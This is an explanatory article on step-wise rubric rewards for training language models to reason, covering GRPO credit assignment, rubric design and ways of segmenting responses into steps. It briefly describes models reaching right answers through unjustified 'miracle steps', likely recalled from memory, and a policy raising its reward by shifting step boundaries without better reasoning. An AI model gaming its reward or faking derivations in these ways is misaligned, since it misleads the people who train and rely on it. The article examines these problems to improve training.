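# Step-wise rubric rewards: crediting each step of a model's reasoning, and what this demands of segmentation and judging

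## Rubric rewards, reasoning steps and the problem of sharing out credit

Step-wise rubric rewards are a technique for training large language models to reason. A rubric is a short list of criteria for one problem, such as including a certain derivation, avoiding a certain mistake, or ending with a certain value. A second language model, the judge, checks which criteria a response meets. Most training methods that use rubrics add up these decisions into one score for the whole response. In step-wise methods, the judge also identifies the reasoning step that each criterion concerns, and the reward or penalty goes to that step. Most of this work dates from 2026, but it addresses an old problem in reinforcement learning called credit assignment, which is to work out how much each part of a long sequence of decisions contributed to the result.

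### Tokens, rollouts and advantages

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The training program gives the model, called the policy, a problem, samples a complete response, called a rollout, and scores it. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of good rollouts become more likely and the tokens of bad ones less likely. In mathematics, the score is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, a set of tests determines the score. A score that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward.

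Raw scores make a poor guide, because problems differ in difficulty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reward of 0.6, which may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic. Training algorithms therefore work with an advantage, a number that expresses how much better a rollout did than one would have expected on that problem. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its expectation from a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a comparison among rollouts, under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The program samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and measures each against the others. If the group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

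$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the rollout receives this same number.

If four of the eight rollouts in a group reach the right answer, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in a right-answer rollout gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and every token in a wrong-answer rollout gets −1. If only one of the eight is right, its tokens get about +2.65 and those in the other rollouts get about −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the numerator is zero for every rollout and the group provides no learning signal. Dividing by the standard deviation has its critics. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to problems on which the rollouts mostly agree, and some later methods leave it out.

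The update raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to its advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also clips the update to limit how far it can move a token's probability, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but the advantage determines the direction of the reward's effect. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that when the reward depends only on the finished output, the advantage is the same at every position in a rollout. This follows from the advantage formula, which does not include position. GRPO can therefore distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within a rollout. If a solution succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the filler around it just as strongly as that step.

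### Rubrics and the single score

An outcome reward needs an answer that a program can check, and many useful tasks have no such answer. A medical reply, for example, may name the right diagnosis but omit when the patient should go to hospital. Rubrics can be used to score such responses. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The criteria are written in ordinary language, and an evaluator can check each one independently. Each criterion is called a rubric item, and the judge's decision on one item for one response is called a verdict.

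Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out what has become the standard way to turn verdicts into a reward. It usually goes by the initials RaR. A strong language model, with a reference answer to hand, first writes 7 to 20 items for each problem and labels each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. The judge then returns a 1 or a 0 for every item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the response meets:

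$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is the verdict on item j and w_j is its weight, which is 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfalls are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. In a variant that did somewhat better in the paper's tests, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. In both versions, GRPO uses the single score in place of the outcome reward. This is a response-level reward, meaning that the same score applies to every token. An outcome reward is the special case of a rubric with one item, "the final answer is right".

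Adding rubric scores into a single reward loses the judge's distinction between correct and incorrect steps. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a rubric for finding xy + 1/(xy), given that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. The neat solution multiplies the two equations to get xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, then subtracts 2 to reach 10. The rubric has items for the multiplication, the expansion and the subtraction, a warning against losing the 2, and a check on the final value. Suppose a rollout multiplies the equations, loses the 2 in the expansion and answers 12. On a shortened rubric of four items (multiplication 0.7, expansion 1.0, pitfall 0.9, final value 1.0), it earns only the 0.7 for multiplication out of a possible 3.6, a reward of 0.19. If the rest of the group does better, every token in the rollout gets a negative advantage, including the tokens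 that multiplied the equations, even though the judge passed that step.

Rewards for individual steps are older than rubric rewards. A process reward model is a network that gives each step of a solution a score, and *DeepSeekMath* already tried one with GRPO in 2024, crediting each token with the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. Such a model supplies no stated reason for a score, and Xie and colleagues complain of "opaque scalars". (Their other complaint, that these models need massive human annotation, is weaker, since two of the three works they cite there advertise automatic labelling in their titles.)

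### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Sharing credit evenly across the steps of a successful rollout can do harm when the right answer came from faulty reasoning. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Four annotators examined solutions in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached the correct answer by faulty means after outcome-only training. They sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common, with 34 instances, was skipping a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Another 21 were what the paper calls miracle steps, where the derivation breaks down and the correct expression then appears without justification. In one case, the problem asks for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tries two pairs, both of which fail, then writes down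 the correct pair with no derivation, checks it only for n = 1, and states that it is the only solution.

Memorized answers are a likely source of miracle steps. When Yuan and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the problems where it had reached the correct answer through other kinds of unsound reasoning. They rightly call the link correlational, since easy problems or good guesses could produce some of the same pattern. An outcome reward gives a miracle step full credit whatever its source.

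Their remedy was to train a reward model to read a problem-specific rubric and score the entire solution from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell to 50, compared with 175 under outcome-only training. So a rubric can discourage unsound reasoning even when the reward is a single number. Any argument for scoring individual steps has to show that doing so improves on that single score.

### How often credit and correctness part ways

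Xie and colleagues tried to measure this using 1,000 random solutions from Qwen3-8B, with its "thinking" mode off, on a mathematics training set. They divided each solution into steps and had a judge model mark each step correct or incorrect. Their published counts add up to 997 solutions and 5,180 steps.

| Final answer | Steps, according to the judge | Solutions | Steps | Steps at odds with the answer |
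|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All correct | 194 | 1,012 | None |
| Right | At least one wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 wrong |
| Wrong | All correct | 18 | 101 | 101 correct |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,521 correct |

The judge marked 350 of the 1,928 steps in right-answer solutions (18.2%) as wrong, and a reward based on the final answer reinforces all 350. The judge marked 1,622 of the 3,252 steps in wrong-answer solutions (49.9%) as correct, and the same reward penalizes all of those. Overall, 38% of steps get a signal that contradicts the judge's marking. Half of the right-answer solutions contain at least one step that the judge marked wrong.

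These figures are the main motivation for Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), which Xie and colleagues propose. SRaR ties each rubric item to a step and adds a reward for that step to the outcome advantage. Unlike RaR, it needs segmentation (dividing a response into steps with known token ranges) and step attribution (matching each verdict to the step it concerns). Both take effort and can go wrong, so it matters how reliable the 18.2% and 49.9% figures are.

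The 49.9% figure depends heavily on how the judge interpreted "correct". Its prompt supplied the true answer to the problem and presented the earlier steps as "assumed correct". The rollout that lost the 2 wrote xy + 1/(xy) = 12 and then concluded that the answer is 12. That conclusion follows from the previous line, so under this prompt the judge could count the step as correct, although it only passes an error along. The 49.9% therefore includes both good work from before the solution went wrong and valid deductions from a false premise afterwards, and the counts do not separate them. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, asks only for the earliest error, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps becomes "ambiguous or debatable". A count that stopped at the first error would be lower than 49.9%, perhaps much lower.

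The same instruction has the opposite effect on the 18.2%. In a right-answer solution, a step that inherits an earlier mistake also escapes blame, so 350 is closer to a count of new errors than a count of all the steps they affect. Including the true answer in the prompt may raise or lower the count, because it helps the judge catch a step that reaches a wrong value but may also make the judge lenient towards a miracle step, which reaches the right value without justification. There is no direct check on any of this. Xie and colleagues do report a comparison with human annotators, but it covers the judge that scores rubric items during training, which works from a different prompt.

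One row of the table hints at how reliable the judge is. In 18 of the 609 solutions with wrong answers (3%), every step passed. Sound steps all the way to the end should produce a right answer, so either the judge missed an error, the solution left something out or stopped short, or the answer check failed. Xie and colleagues also used the same prompt on AIME 2025, a hard American competition paper, where every step passed in 4 of the 26 wrong-answer solutions from the original Qwen3-8B (15%). The sample is tiny, but the higher rate is what one would expect if the judge misses more errors on harder problems.

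A correct step may also not be useful. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), a paper on redundant reasoning, proposes that a step should earn more credit when later reasoning uses its information and it contributes to the final answer. By that standard, many correct steps deserve very little. Several of the solutions that Xie and colleagues print begin with a step headed "Understand the problem", which mostly restates the question and can hardly be wrong. If each of the 609 wrong-answer solutions opened with a correct step like this, leaving those steps out would lower the share of correct steps from 49.9% to about 38%. The real adjustment is unknown, but the 49.9% figure clearly depends on how much padding the model writes.

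### Noise and wrong lessons

Even with a perfect judge, these percentages would not exactly measure the harm done in training, partly because "penalised" is not always accurate. Xie and colleagues sorted the solutions by final answer, but under RaR the sign of the advantage depends on how a response's rubric score compares with the rest of its group. A wrong answer with a decent rubric score therefore gets a positive advantage in a weak group. With outcome-only GRPO, the sign does follow the answer, except where every rollout in the group has failed. *InT* (2026), a method for correcting failed solutions, notes that advantages in such groups collapse to zero. Training then does not discourage the good steps in those rollouts, but it does not reinforce them either, which is a real loss on hard problems.

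Averaging across rollouts matters more. Suppose all eight rollouts for the example problem begin by multiplying the equations, and four go on to the right answer. The multiplication then receives four pushes of +1 and four of −1, which roughly cancel. Training makes a correct step less likely only if the step appears more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, and most correct steps presumably do not. This is why outcome-only training works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "Use outcome rewards and rely on many samples" first among common responses to the credit problem. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, an answer-only variant of GRPO called DAPO raised Qwen3-8B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 67.3%, even though the diagnostic shows that the outcome signal often conflicts with the correctness of individual steps.

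The 49.9%, then, looks mostly like noise, but noise cancels out only over many rollouts, and the usual group has eight. The problem also gets worse with length. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines answer checks with step scores, argues that uniform credit is especially troublesome in long mathematical reasoning, where only a few intermediate steps settle the answer. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes the plainest case, in which a rollout reasons correctly for most of its length and then goes wrong at one step. Training penalises the tokens before that step as much as those after it. If the reward could locate that step, the model would learn from one such rollout what it needs many to learn from an outcome reward.

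The 18.2% is smaller, but some of the steps behind it are a more serious problem. A harmless slip that the solution later corrects, or that doesn't affect the answer, will also occur in failed rollouts, so the credit it gets averages out. A jump to a remembered answer occurs mainly in rollouts that end up right, because it leads to the right answer. Its positive updates therefore accumulate, and more samples only reinforce it. The outcome reward can't correct this, since the jump does raise the chance of a right answer. Only a reward that evaluates the reasoning can penalize it. The counts don't show how many of the 350 wrong steps are of this kind.

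### The same conflict between criteria

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where each problem has one checkable answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, looked for a related conflict in open-ended medical and scientific questions, comparing criteria where Xie and colleagues had compared steps. They start from a convenient fact about RaR. If one skips the division by the standard deviation, a response's advantage splits exactly into one contribution per rubric item:

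$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j)}{\text{total positive weight}}$$

where s_j is the weight of item j, z_ij is the verdict on it for response i, and z̄_j is the average verdict on it across the group. A response earns credit on an item for doing better than its group did on that item, and the credits add up to the overall advantage.

Credits from different rubric items can also cancel. Suppose two items have equal weight, each is met by half the group, and a response meets the first but misses the second. Its credits are +0.25 and −0.25, so its advantage is zero and it has no effect on training, although the judge found one thing to encourage and one to discourage. When the credits only partly cancel, the larger side sets the sign of the advantage for the whole response. Zhu and colleagues found that in 54.6% of rollouts in medicine and 50.4% in science, at least one item's credit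 had the opposite sign to the response's overall advantage. Uniform credit in these rollouts reinforces some content that violated a criterion, or suppresses some that satisfied one.

The "at least one" threshold is easy to meet when the average question has about 7.5 items. If seven of eight responses meet an item, a response that meets it gets only an eighth of the item's weight as credit, yet a credit this small with the wrong sign counts as a conflict just as a large one would. The rate therefore shows that criteria often disagree, but not how much this distorts the learning signal.

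It also leaves open where in the response the disagreement lies. Zhu and colleagues' method spreads each item's credit over the tokens that seem most relevant to it. Such tokens usually exist when the response meets the item, but a missed item is harder to place. If the medical reply never mentions when to go to hospital, the fault is a missing sentence, and no token is an obvious place to assign the blame.

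## Writing rubric items that can be tied to a step

The wording of a rubric item largely decides whether a judge can tie it to a step. When a medical reply meets the item "Names when to go to hospital", the judge can point to the step that does so. "The explanation is clear" describes the whole response, so a judge that must answer with a step number can only pick one arbitrarily. SRaR's judge can instead return 0 for an item that spans the whole solution and −1 for an item with no relevant step. But an item that usually gets either value is of no use for crediting individual steps.

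Chen and colleagues call an item atomic when it can be reduced to one yes-or-no question about whether a response did something, not how well. In step-wise methods, atomic items also make it easier to locate a failure. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train agents that carry out long tasks by writing code. Its instructions for writing items give a bad example that requires the agent both to log in correctly and to use the right method for fetching long lists. The agent does these things in different turns, so a failed verdict doesn't show which turn was at fault. The instructions also reject "the agent must be thorough" in favor of "the agent checks all pages until receiving an empty result". A judge can trace a failure on the second item to the turn where the agent stopped fetching pages, which isn't possible with the first.

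An item can also be too short. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, write rubrics for mathematics problems with pictures. They criticise an earlier method whose key steps were a few words each, because a judge could do little more than look for keywords. Their own items are full statements averaging about 23 words, and a judge can match one to a solution that uses different letters for the same lengths. They require calculations to appear in the solution's text, but explanations may be implicit. They also tell the judge that a right angle at OAB does not satisfy an item about a right angle at OAC.

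### The items in an SRaR rubric

Xie and colleagues use four types of item. A SUGGEST item describes a reasoning step that any standard solution should contain. A PITFALL item describes a common mistake, and a BONUS item describes something beyond the standard route, such as a shorter derivation. An ANSWER item checks the final value and earns no step reward, because the outcome reward already covers it. The table gives the rubric for the earlier problem, which asks for xy + 1/(xy) when x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4.

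| Type | Item, slightly shortened | Where a judge could place it |
|---|---|---|
| SUGGEST | Multiplies the two equations to get a product of 12 | The step that multiplies |
| SUGGEST | Expands the product correctly to xy + 2 + 1/(xy) | The step that expands |
| SUGGEST | From xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, states that xy + 1/(xy) = 10 | The step that subtracts |
| PITFALL | Expands the product wrongly, especially by omitting the 2 | The step with the wrong expansion, if there is one |
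| BONUS | Finds the value from the expansion without solving for x or y | No single step |
| ANSWER | The final value is 10 | The last step |

Unlike RaR, SRaR words a pitfall as the mistake itself, and the judge marks it as met when the solution contains that mistake. This suits step attribution because a mistake such as losing the 2 occurs in a particular line, while the absence of a mistake is a property of the whole solution.

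This rubric can count one mistake twice, since a solution that loses the 2 triggers the PITFALL and also fails the second SUGGEST item. To prevent this, Gandhi and colleagues tell the model that writes their items to merge any two that would fail because of the same mistake. The BONUS item is hard to tie to a step because it depends on what the whole solution leaves out. It is also nearly redundant, since a solution that meets the three SUGGEST items will almost always meet it too.

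Xie and colleagues' summary of the types fits these examples poorly. They write that SUGGEST items reinforce "clear step structure, logical coherence, explicit derivations", but the first two are qualities of the whole response. Their actual instructions are better because they require one specific scoring point per line, which a judge can check from the text, and forbid items about formatting. Both rubrics printed in the paper follow these instructions.

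### Rubrics from right and wrong solutions

SRaR builds its rubrics in three stages. GPT-5 first solves each problem several times. SRaR then sorts the solutions into correct and flawed ones by comparing them with the known answer. Finally, GPT-5 receives both labelled groups and the known answer, and writes a rubric of at most eight lines that captures what separates the groups. Every rubric must include SUGGEST and ANSWER items, while GPT-5 adds PITFALL and BONUS items only when it is confident.

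Comparing right and wrong solutions should reveal where solutions tend to go wrong, which is where step credit is most useful. But the wrong solutions come from GPT-5, and the models in training are the much weaker Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Xie and colleagues argue that the items target errors the models in training are likely to make, but this is true only to the extent that those models fail in the same places as GPT-5. On easy problems, GPT-5 presumably gets every attempt right, leaving no flawed solution to compare. The warning about the lost 2 may therefore be a guess about what a weaker solver would do.

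The finished set covers 16,560 problems, averaging 7.53 items each: 4.59 SUGGEST, 1.26 PITFALL, 0.67 BONUS and one ANSWER. All but the ANSWER item can be used for step rewards, which leaves about six and a half items per problem. Xie and colleagues told GPT-5 not to pad the rubric to the eight-line limit, but the median rubric has eight items, so some items are probably filler.

As a quality check, another model, Gemini-3-Flash, examined 51,583 items from about 8,000 problems and accepted 98.0% of them. PITFALL items had the lowest acceptance rate, at 96.3%. Two of the authors also marked 100 items and agreed with Gemini on 92%, which suggests that the 98.0% figure is optimistic. If the 100 items were a random sample, Gemini would have rejected about two of them, so its rejections can explain at most two of the eight disagreements. The other six or more must be items that Gemini accepted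 and the authors rejected. By the authors' standard, roughly 6 to 10% of the items are therefore faulty, although a sample of 100 is too small to give a precise rate.

Gemini checked whether each item was mathematically correct, relevant to the problem and labelled with the right type. It also didn't check whether the item could be tied to a step, so an item like the BONUS one above can pass even though it belongs to no particular step.

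### One model's route to the answer

A rubric that comes from one model may favour that model's way of solving the problem. With the two equations from earlier, a solver could eliminate y, reach 4x² − 12x + 3 = 0, find that xy is 5 + 2√6 or 5 − 2√6, and add the reciprocal to get 10. This is laborious, but every step is correct. It misses the first two SUGGEST items and the BONUS, and a strict judge would also fail it on the third SUGGEST item, so the rubric gives its steps little or no credit.

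There is a hint of this in Xie and colleagues' data. In 100 rollouts from training, solutions with right answers met 74.2% of their SUGGEST items, compared with 24.7% for solutions with wrong answers. The items therefore track correctness, but the right solutions still missed about a quarter of the steps that any standard solution is supposed to contain. Some of them may have skipped a line, and the judge will have made some mistakes, but others presumably took a different route.

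Xie and colleagues acknowledge the risk. To address it, they have GPT-5 compare several independent solutions, so that no rubric follows just one of them. They say they sampled these solutions without asking for a step format, but the sampling prompt they print includes a request for numbered steps. Either way, solutions from one model may all take the same approach. They leave using several models and adding human checks to future work.

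The rubric items a model writes also depend partly on chance. Gandhi and colleagues compared the items GPT-5.4 wrote after seeing two different rollouts of the same task. Fewer than half of the items in one set had a match in the other. The comparison covers only 24 pairs, but it suggests that any one rubric is one of many the same model could have written.

Jia and colleagues draw rubric items from the solutions of the model they are training, so they don't need a stronger model's solutions. After a first round of ordinary outcome training, the model solves each problem eight times. If more than three solutions reach the right answer, a second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the correct ones and turns the steps they share into rubric items, or checkpoints. They reason that a step found in most correct solutions is probably essential, while a step found in only one is probably a detour or a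 lucky error. If correct solutions take two different routes, steps specific to either one should drop out, which makes the rubric fairer but shorter.

Recurring steps aren't always correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake and still reach the right answer. Jia and colleagues therefore tell gpt-oss-120b to verify each calculation and leave out any that are wrong, however often they appear. Two graduate students gave 100 of the resulting rubrics an average rating of 4.18 out of 5.

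The method produced rubrics for 26,144 of 38,870 problems (67.3%), with an average of 3.47 items each. Most of the remaining third must be problems that the model solved in at most three of eight attempts, and these are where step credit would help most. The method doesn't use wrong solutions, so its rubrics don't include pitfalls. SRaR can cover these harder problems because GPT-5 solves more of them, but its rubrics then carry over GPT-5's habits.

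AutoRubric combines the share of checkpoints a response meets with the outcome reward, and applies the result to the whole response rather than to individual steps. Even without step credit, the checkpoints make a difference. Across five benchmarks, 53.2% of the trained model's answers were right and agreed with the reasoning before them, compared with 49.4% when the judge scored the reasoning without a problem-specific rubric. A fair test of step credit therefore has to separate its effect from that of the rubric items.

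### A fixed rubric against rubrics for each task

Gandhi and colleagues ran such a test by training Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent writes code to do tasks for a user. Each block of code counted as one step. The whole reward came from rubric verdicts, with no check on whether the agent had completed the task.

One version used a fixed rubric of 21 general criteria, such as "Protects secret values", "Fetches complete data" and "Handles time correctly". GPT-5.4 had drawn them up before training from 720 rollouts of the untrained model. In the other version, GPT-5.4 wrote a new rubric each time a task came up. It proposed items from the task and from each of the task's six rollouts, then merged them into one set. For a task that involved accepting pending payment requests from coworkers and friends, the items included "Used contacts for eligibility" and "Checks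 funding before approval". Of the 6,245 distinct items produced this way, 84.4% applied to a single task. In both versions, the training program dropped any item that no rollout in the group had failed.

Each version ran with and without step credit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on AppWorld's normal test and the percentage solved in all three attempts on its harder challenge test.

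| Rubric | Normal test, no step credit | Normal test, step credit | Challenge test, no step credit | Challenge test, step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 81.1 | 81.9 | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| Task-specific | 82.1 | 85.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 |

On the normal test, step credit raised the score by 0.8 points with the fixed rubric and by 3.2 with the task-specific ones. The 0.8-point gain is smaller than the usual difference between checkpoints of a single training run, so it may be noise. On the challenge test, step credit lowered the score by 3.7 points with the fixed rubric and raised it by 1.4 with the task-specific ones, but the fixed rubric without step credit had the best challenge result in the table. The evidence for combining task-specific items with step credit therefore comes mostly from the normal test, and from one training run per version.

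Gandhi and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern: general criteria give the judge too little to attribute to particular steps, and step credit rarely had anything to act on with the fixed rubric.

DRACO takes a rollout's advantage from GRPO and redistributes it among the steps according to the share of items passed at each step. This can distinguish between steps only when the rollout passes some items and fails others. If it passes four items and fails a fifth, the steps tied to the failure have a lower pass rate than the others, and credit can move away from them. If it passes all five, every step has a pass rate of 100% and gets an equal share, even if one step accounts for three of the passes and another for only one. The shares are also equal when every item fails. Unanimous verdicts can still affect whether the rollout as a whole does better or worse than its group.

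Gandhi and colleagues say that training then reduces exactly to ordinary GRPO. That is slightly off, because equal shares go to steps rather than tokens. A token in a short step is therefore still weighted more heavily than one in a long step, though none of that difference comes from the judge.

Step credit was inactive in 76.4% of rollouts with the fixed rubric and 48.1% with the task-specific ones. These figures include rollouts for which no item survived the filter. Every rollout in those groups has the same reward, so there is no advantage to redistribute.

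The change over time favours the second explanation. During the first ten updates, step credit was inactive in 23.6% of rollouts with the fixed rubric and 29.7% with the task-specific ones, so the fixed criteria produced mixed verdicts slightly more often. In the last quarter of training, those shares had risen to 91.9% for the fixed rubric and 56.5% for the task-specific ones. By then the policy passed nearly every fixed criterion, while GPT-5.4 kept writing new items that at least one rollout failed. Over all of training, 26.7% of verdicts on task-specific items were failures, compared with 5.5% on fixed ones. Step credit seems to have stayed active with the task-specific rubrics largely because their items stayed difficult, and specificity alone would not have been enough.

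The experiment can't fully separate these causes, because the task-specific rubrics were also the ones that changed during training. A third version with task-specific rubrics written once, in advance, would have helped. SRaR's rubrics are of this kind. They may become less useful for distinguishing good steps from bad as the policy learns to meet them, as happened with DRACO's fixed criteria.

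## Dividing a response into steps

A judge can tie a rubric item to a step only if the response has steps, and there is no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping long reasoning early, notes that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research.

Step rewards limit how a response can be divided. The judge reads text but the update acts on tokens, so each step boundary must match an exact position in the token sequence. Steps can't overlap, because a token in two steps would receive two rewards. They don't have to cover the whole response, and tokens outside every step receive only the outcome advantage.

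Steps also need to be the right size. A step that contains several operations gets a single reward for all of them, which is the problem with response-level rewards on a smaller scale. If steps are too small, one operation spreads over several of them and the judge has to pick which one to credit. The policy also shouldn't be able to raise its reward by moving step boundaries without improving its reasoning. This is hard to guarantee because most methods place the boundaries based on text the policy writes.

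The table shows a short solution to the earlier problem, where x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. The policy leaves the 2 out of the expansion and then corrects the mistake. A blank line separates each row from the next, and the numbers show which step each row belongs to under four ways of dividing the solution into steps.

| Text of the solution | Headers | Blank lines | Blank lines after a full stop | Signal words |
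|---|---|---|---|---|
| ### Step 1: Multiply. Multiplying the two equations gives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = 12. | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ### Step 2: Simplify. Expanding the left side gives | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| xy + 1/(xy) = 12. | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait, x · 1/x and 1/y · y are both 1, so | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12. | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Therefore xy + 1/(xy) = 10. | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

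Splitting at headers puts the mistake, its correction and the final subtraction into one step. Splitting at signal words puts the mistake in the same step as the correct multiplication. Splitting at blank lines separates everything, but it also cuts "Expanding the left side gives" off from the equation it introduces. Splitting only at blank lines that follow a full stop works best here because it gives one operation per step, though this depends on how the policy happened to punctuate.

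### Headers that the policy writes

SRaR has the policy divide its own response into steps. The training prompt asks for a solution in several clear steps, each opening with a header of the form "### Step N:", and for a final answer in a box. A program searches the text for the headers and records their character positions. It then converts these to token positions using the tokenizer's offset mapping, which lists the characters where each token starts and ends. If the second header starts at character 140, and token 52 covers characters 140 to 142, then step 1 ends at token 51 and step 2 starts at token 52. The judge sees the same headers and identifies steps by number in its answer.

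Splitting a response at its step headers takes little compute and is exact as long as the policy keeps to the format. Xie and colleagues encourage this with a format reward that makes up 10% of the outcome reward. They checked samples of 10 rollouts throughout training, and nearly all the rollouts had headers. Boxed answers were missing more often, because some responses ran into the length limit. The header check is lenient, though, since a response with its whole solution under "### Step 1" would presumably pass.

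Headers are least reliable when a response goes badly wrong. On one AIME 2025 problem, a model that Xie and colleagues had trained with RaR wrote 33,378 characters without a single header. A model stuck in a loop may also repeat the header "### Step 1", which Xie and colleagues treat as one sign of looping. If the judge then answers "step 1", its answer matches more than one range of tokens.

Requiring the step format does not seem to harm Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained the model with DAPO, the answer-only method, both with and without the format. Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was 67.26% with the format and 67.85% without it. On single benchmarks the gap reached about 3 points, but free format did better on AIME 2024 and the step format did better on AMC 2023, so the difference in the averages looks like noise.

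However, this comparison doesn't test SRaR, because both models learned from final answers alone. Xie and colleagues present it as one of three ablations of their method, which implies that they removed the format from SRaR. SRaR needs step boundaries, so an informative experiment would keep the step rewards and take the boundaries from another source, such as blank lines.

### Blank lines and signal words

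Text without headers usually still has paragraphs. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Reasoning Jury*, a paper on finding faults in long reasoning, that the vast majority of work splits responses at every blank line. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) defend this practice in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* by pointing to PRM800K, a large set of solutions with human labels for each step. Line breaks separate its steps, and the labels suggest that these breaks often coincide with a change of subgoal. Gwak and colleagues concede that researchers have done little to validate any way of segmenting.

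Wang and colleagues describe how splitting a response at blank lines can fail. A blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, and a model that separates its paragraphs with single line breaks produces hardly any cuts. Their remedy is to cut at a blank line only if a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark comes just before it.

That remedy divided the solution in the table cleanly, but it is fragile. Models often write equations as displayed formulas, which end in a formatting mark such as a dollar sign, even when there is a full stop inside. If the solution in the table had used displayed formulas, the pattern would have found no boundary before the end, leaving the whole solution as one step. Wang and colleagues regard the pattern as a stopgap until someone builds a dedicated segmentation model.

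Mapping blank lines to tokens can also cause errors. Belkhiter and colleagues define a step as the text between two occurrences of a delimiter token, and use the blank line as the delimiter. But a tokenizer can merge a full stop and the blank line after it into one token, so a search for the blank-line token alone would miss the boundary. A program can avoid this by searching the text and converting the positions to tokens with an offset mapping, as SRaR does for headers.

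Signal words are another way to divide the output of "thinking" models, which write long exploratory reasoning before presenting a solution. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains such models to reason more briefly. It splits the exploratory part at phrases that express doubt ("Wait"), continuation ("First") or summary ("Therefore"), and merges segments that are too short. A segment that opens with doubt always stays separate from the text before it, because it often begins a redundant check. This helps the method find and discourage such checks, but signal words suit a rubric less well, because a policy can move from one operation to the next without using one, as it does between the multiplication and the faulty expansion in the table.

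The words a model uses also change during training. As Nie and colleagues trained their model, phrases of doubt became much rarer, continuation phrases slightly rarer, and summary phrases slightly more common. They regard the drop in doubt as a success, but it removes cut points from a segmentation that relies on those phrases. A policy can merge a correction with the mistake before it just by no longer writing "Wait".

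### Peaks in the policy's uncertainty

A program can also cut where the policy was unsure what to write next. The usual measure is entropy. If the policy gives each token v in its vocabulary the probability p(v), the entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens have half each, and 1.39 when four have a quarter each. It peaks where the text could easily have continued in several ways. These places often fall on connecting words like "however", so researchers treat them as likely starts of new steps.

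*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) splits a response only at entropy peaks. Its code takes the five tokens with the highest entropy, drops any within ten tokens of one it has already kept, and starts a new segment at each remaining token. A response therefore has at most six segments, regardless of its length.

Entropy is only loosely related to the structure of an argument. Gwak and colleagues warn that high entropy can reflect useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy a sound conclusion or a premature one. A peak may also reflect only a choice of wording, such as "so" or "thus", while a routine operation like subtracting 2 may begin without a peak. And because entropy depends on the policy's current parameters, an update can change the boundaries in the same text. Ding and colleagues, however, expect the peaks to stay in place, citing earlier evidence that tokens with high entropy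 tend to gain more entropy during training.

In *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) combine entropy with signal words. They take the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keep those that mark a transition, such as "thus", "however" or "first". They then enforce a minimum distance between cuts and align each cut with a sentence boundary. The method removes entropy peaks that reflect only wording, and the number of candidates grows with response length. But it can miss a transition that the policy predicts with high confidence. After xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, for example, a well-trained policy might give "Therefore" a probability close to 1, and the word would then not be a candidate.

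### A language model that places the markers

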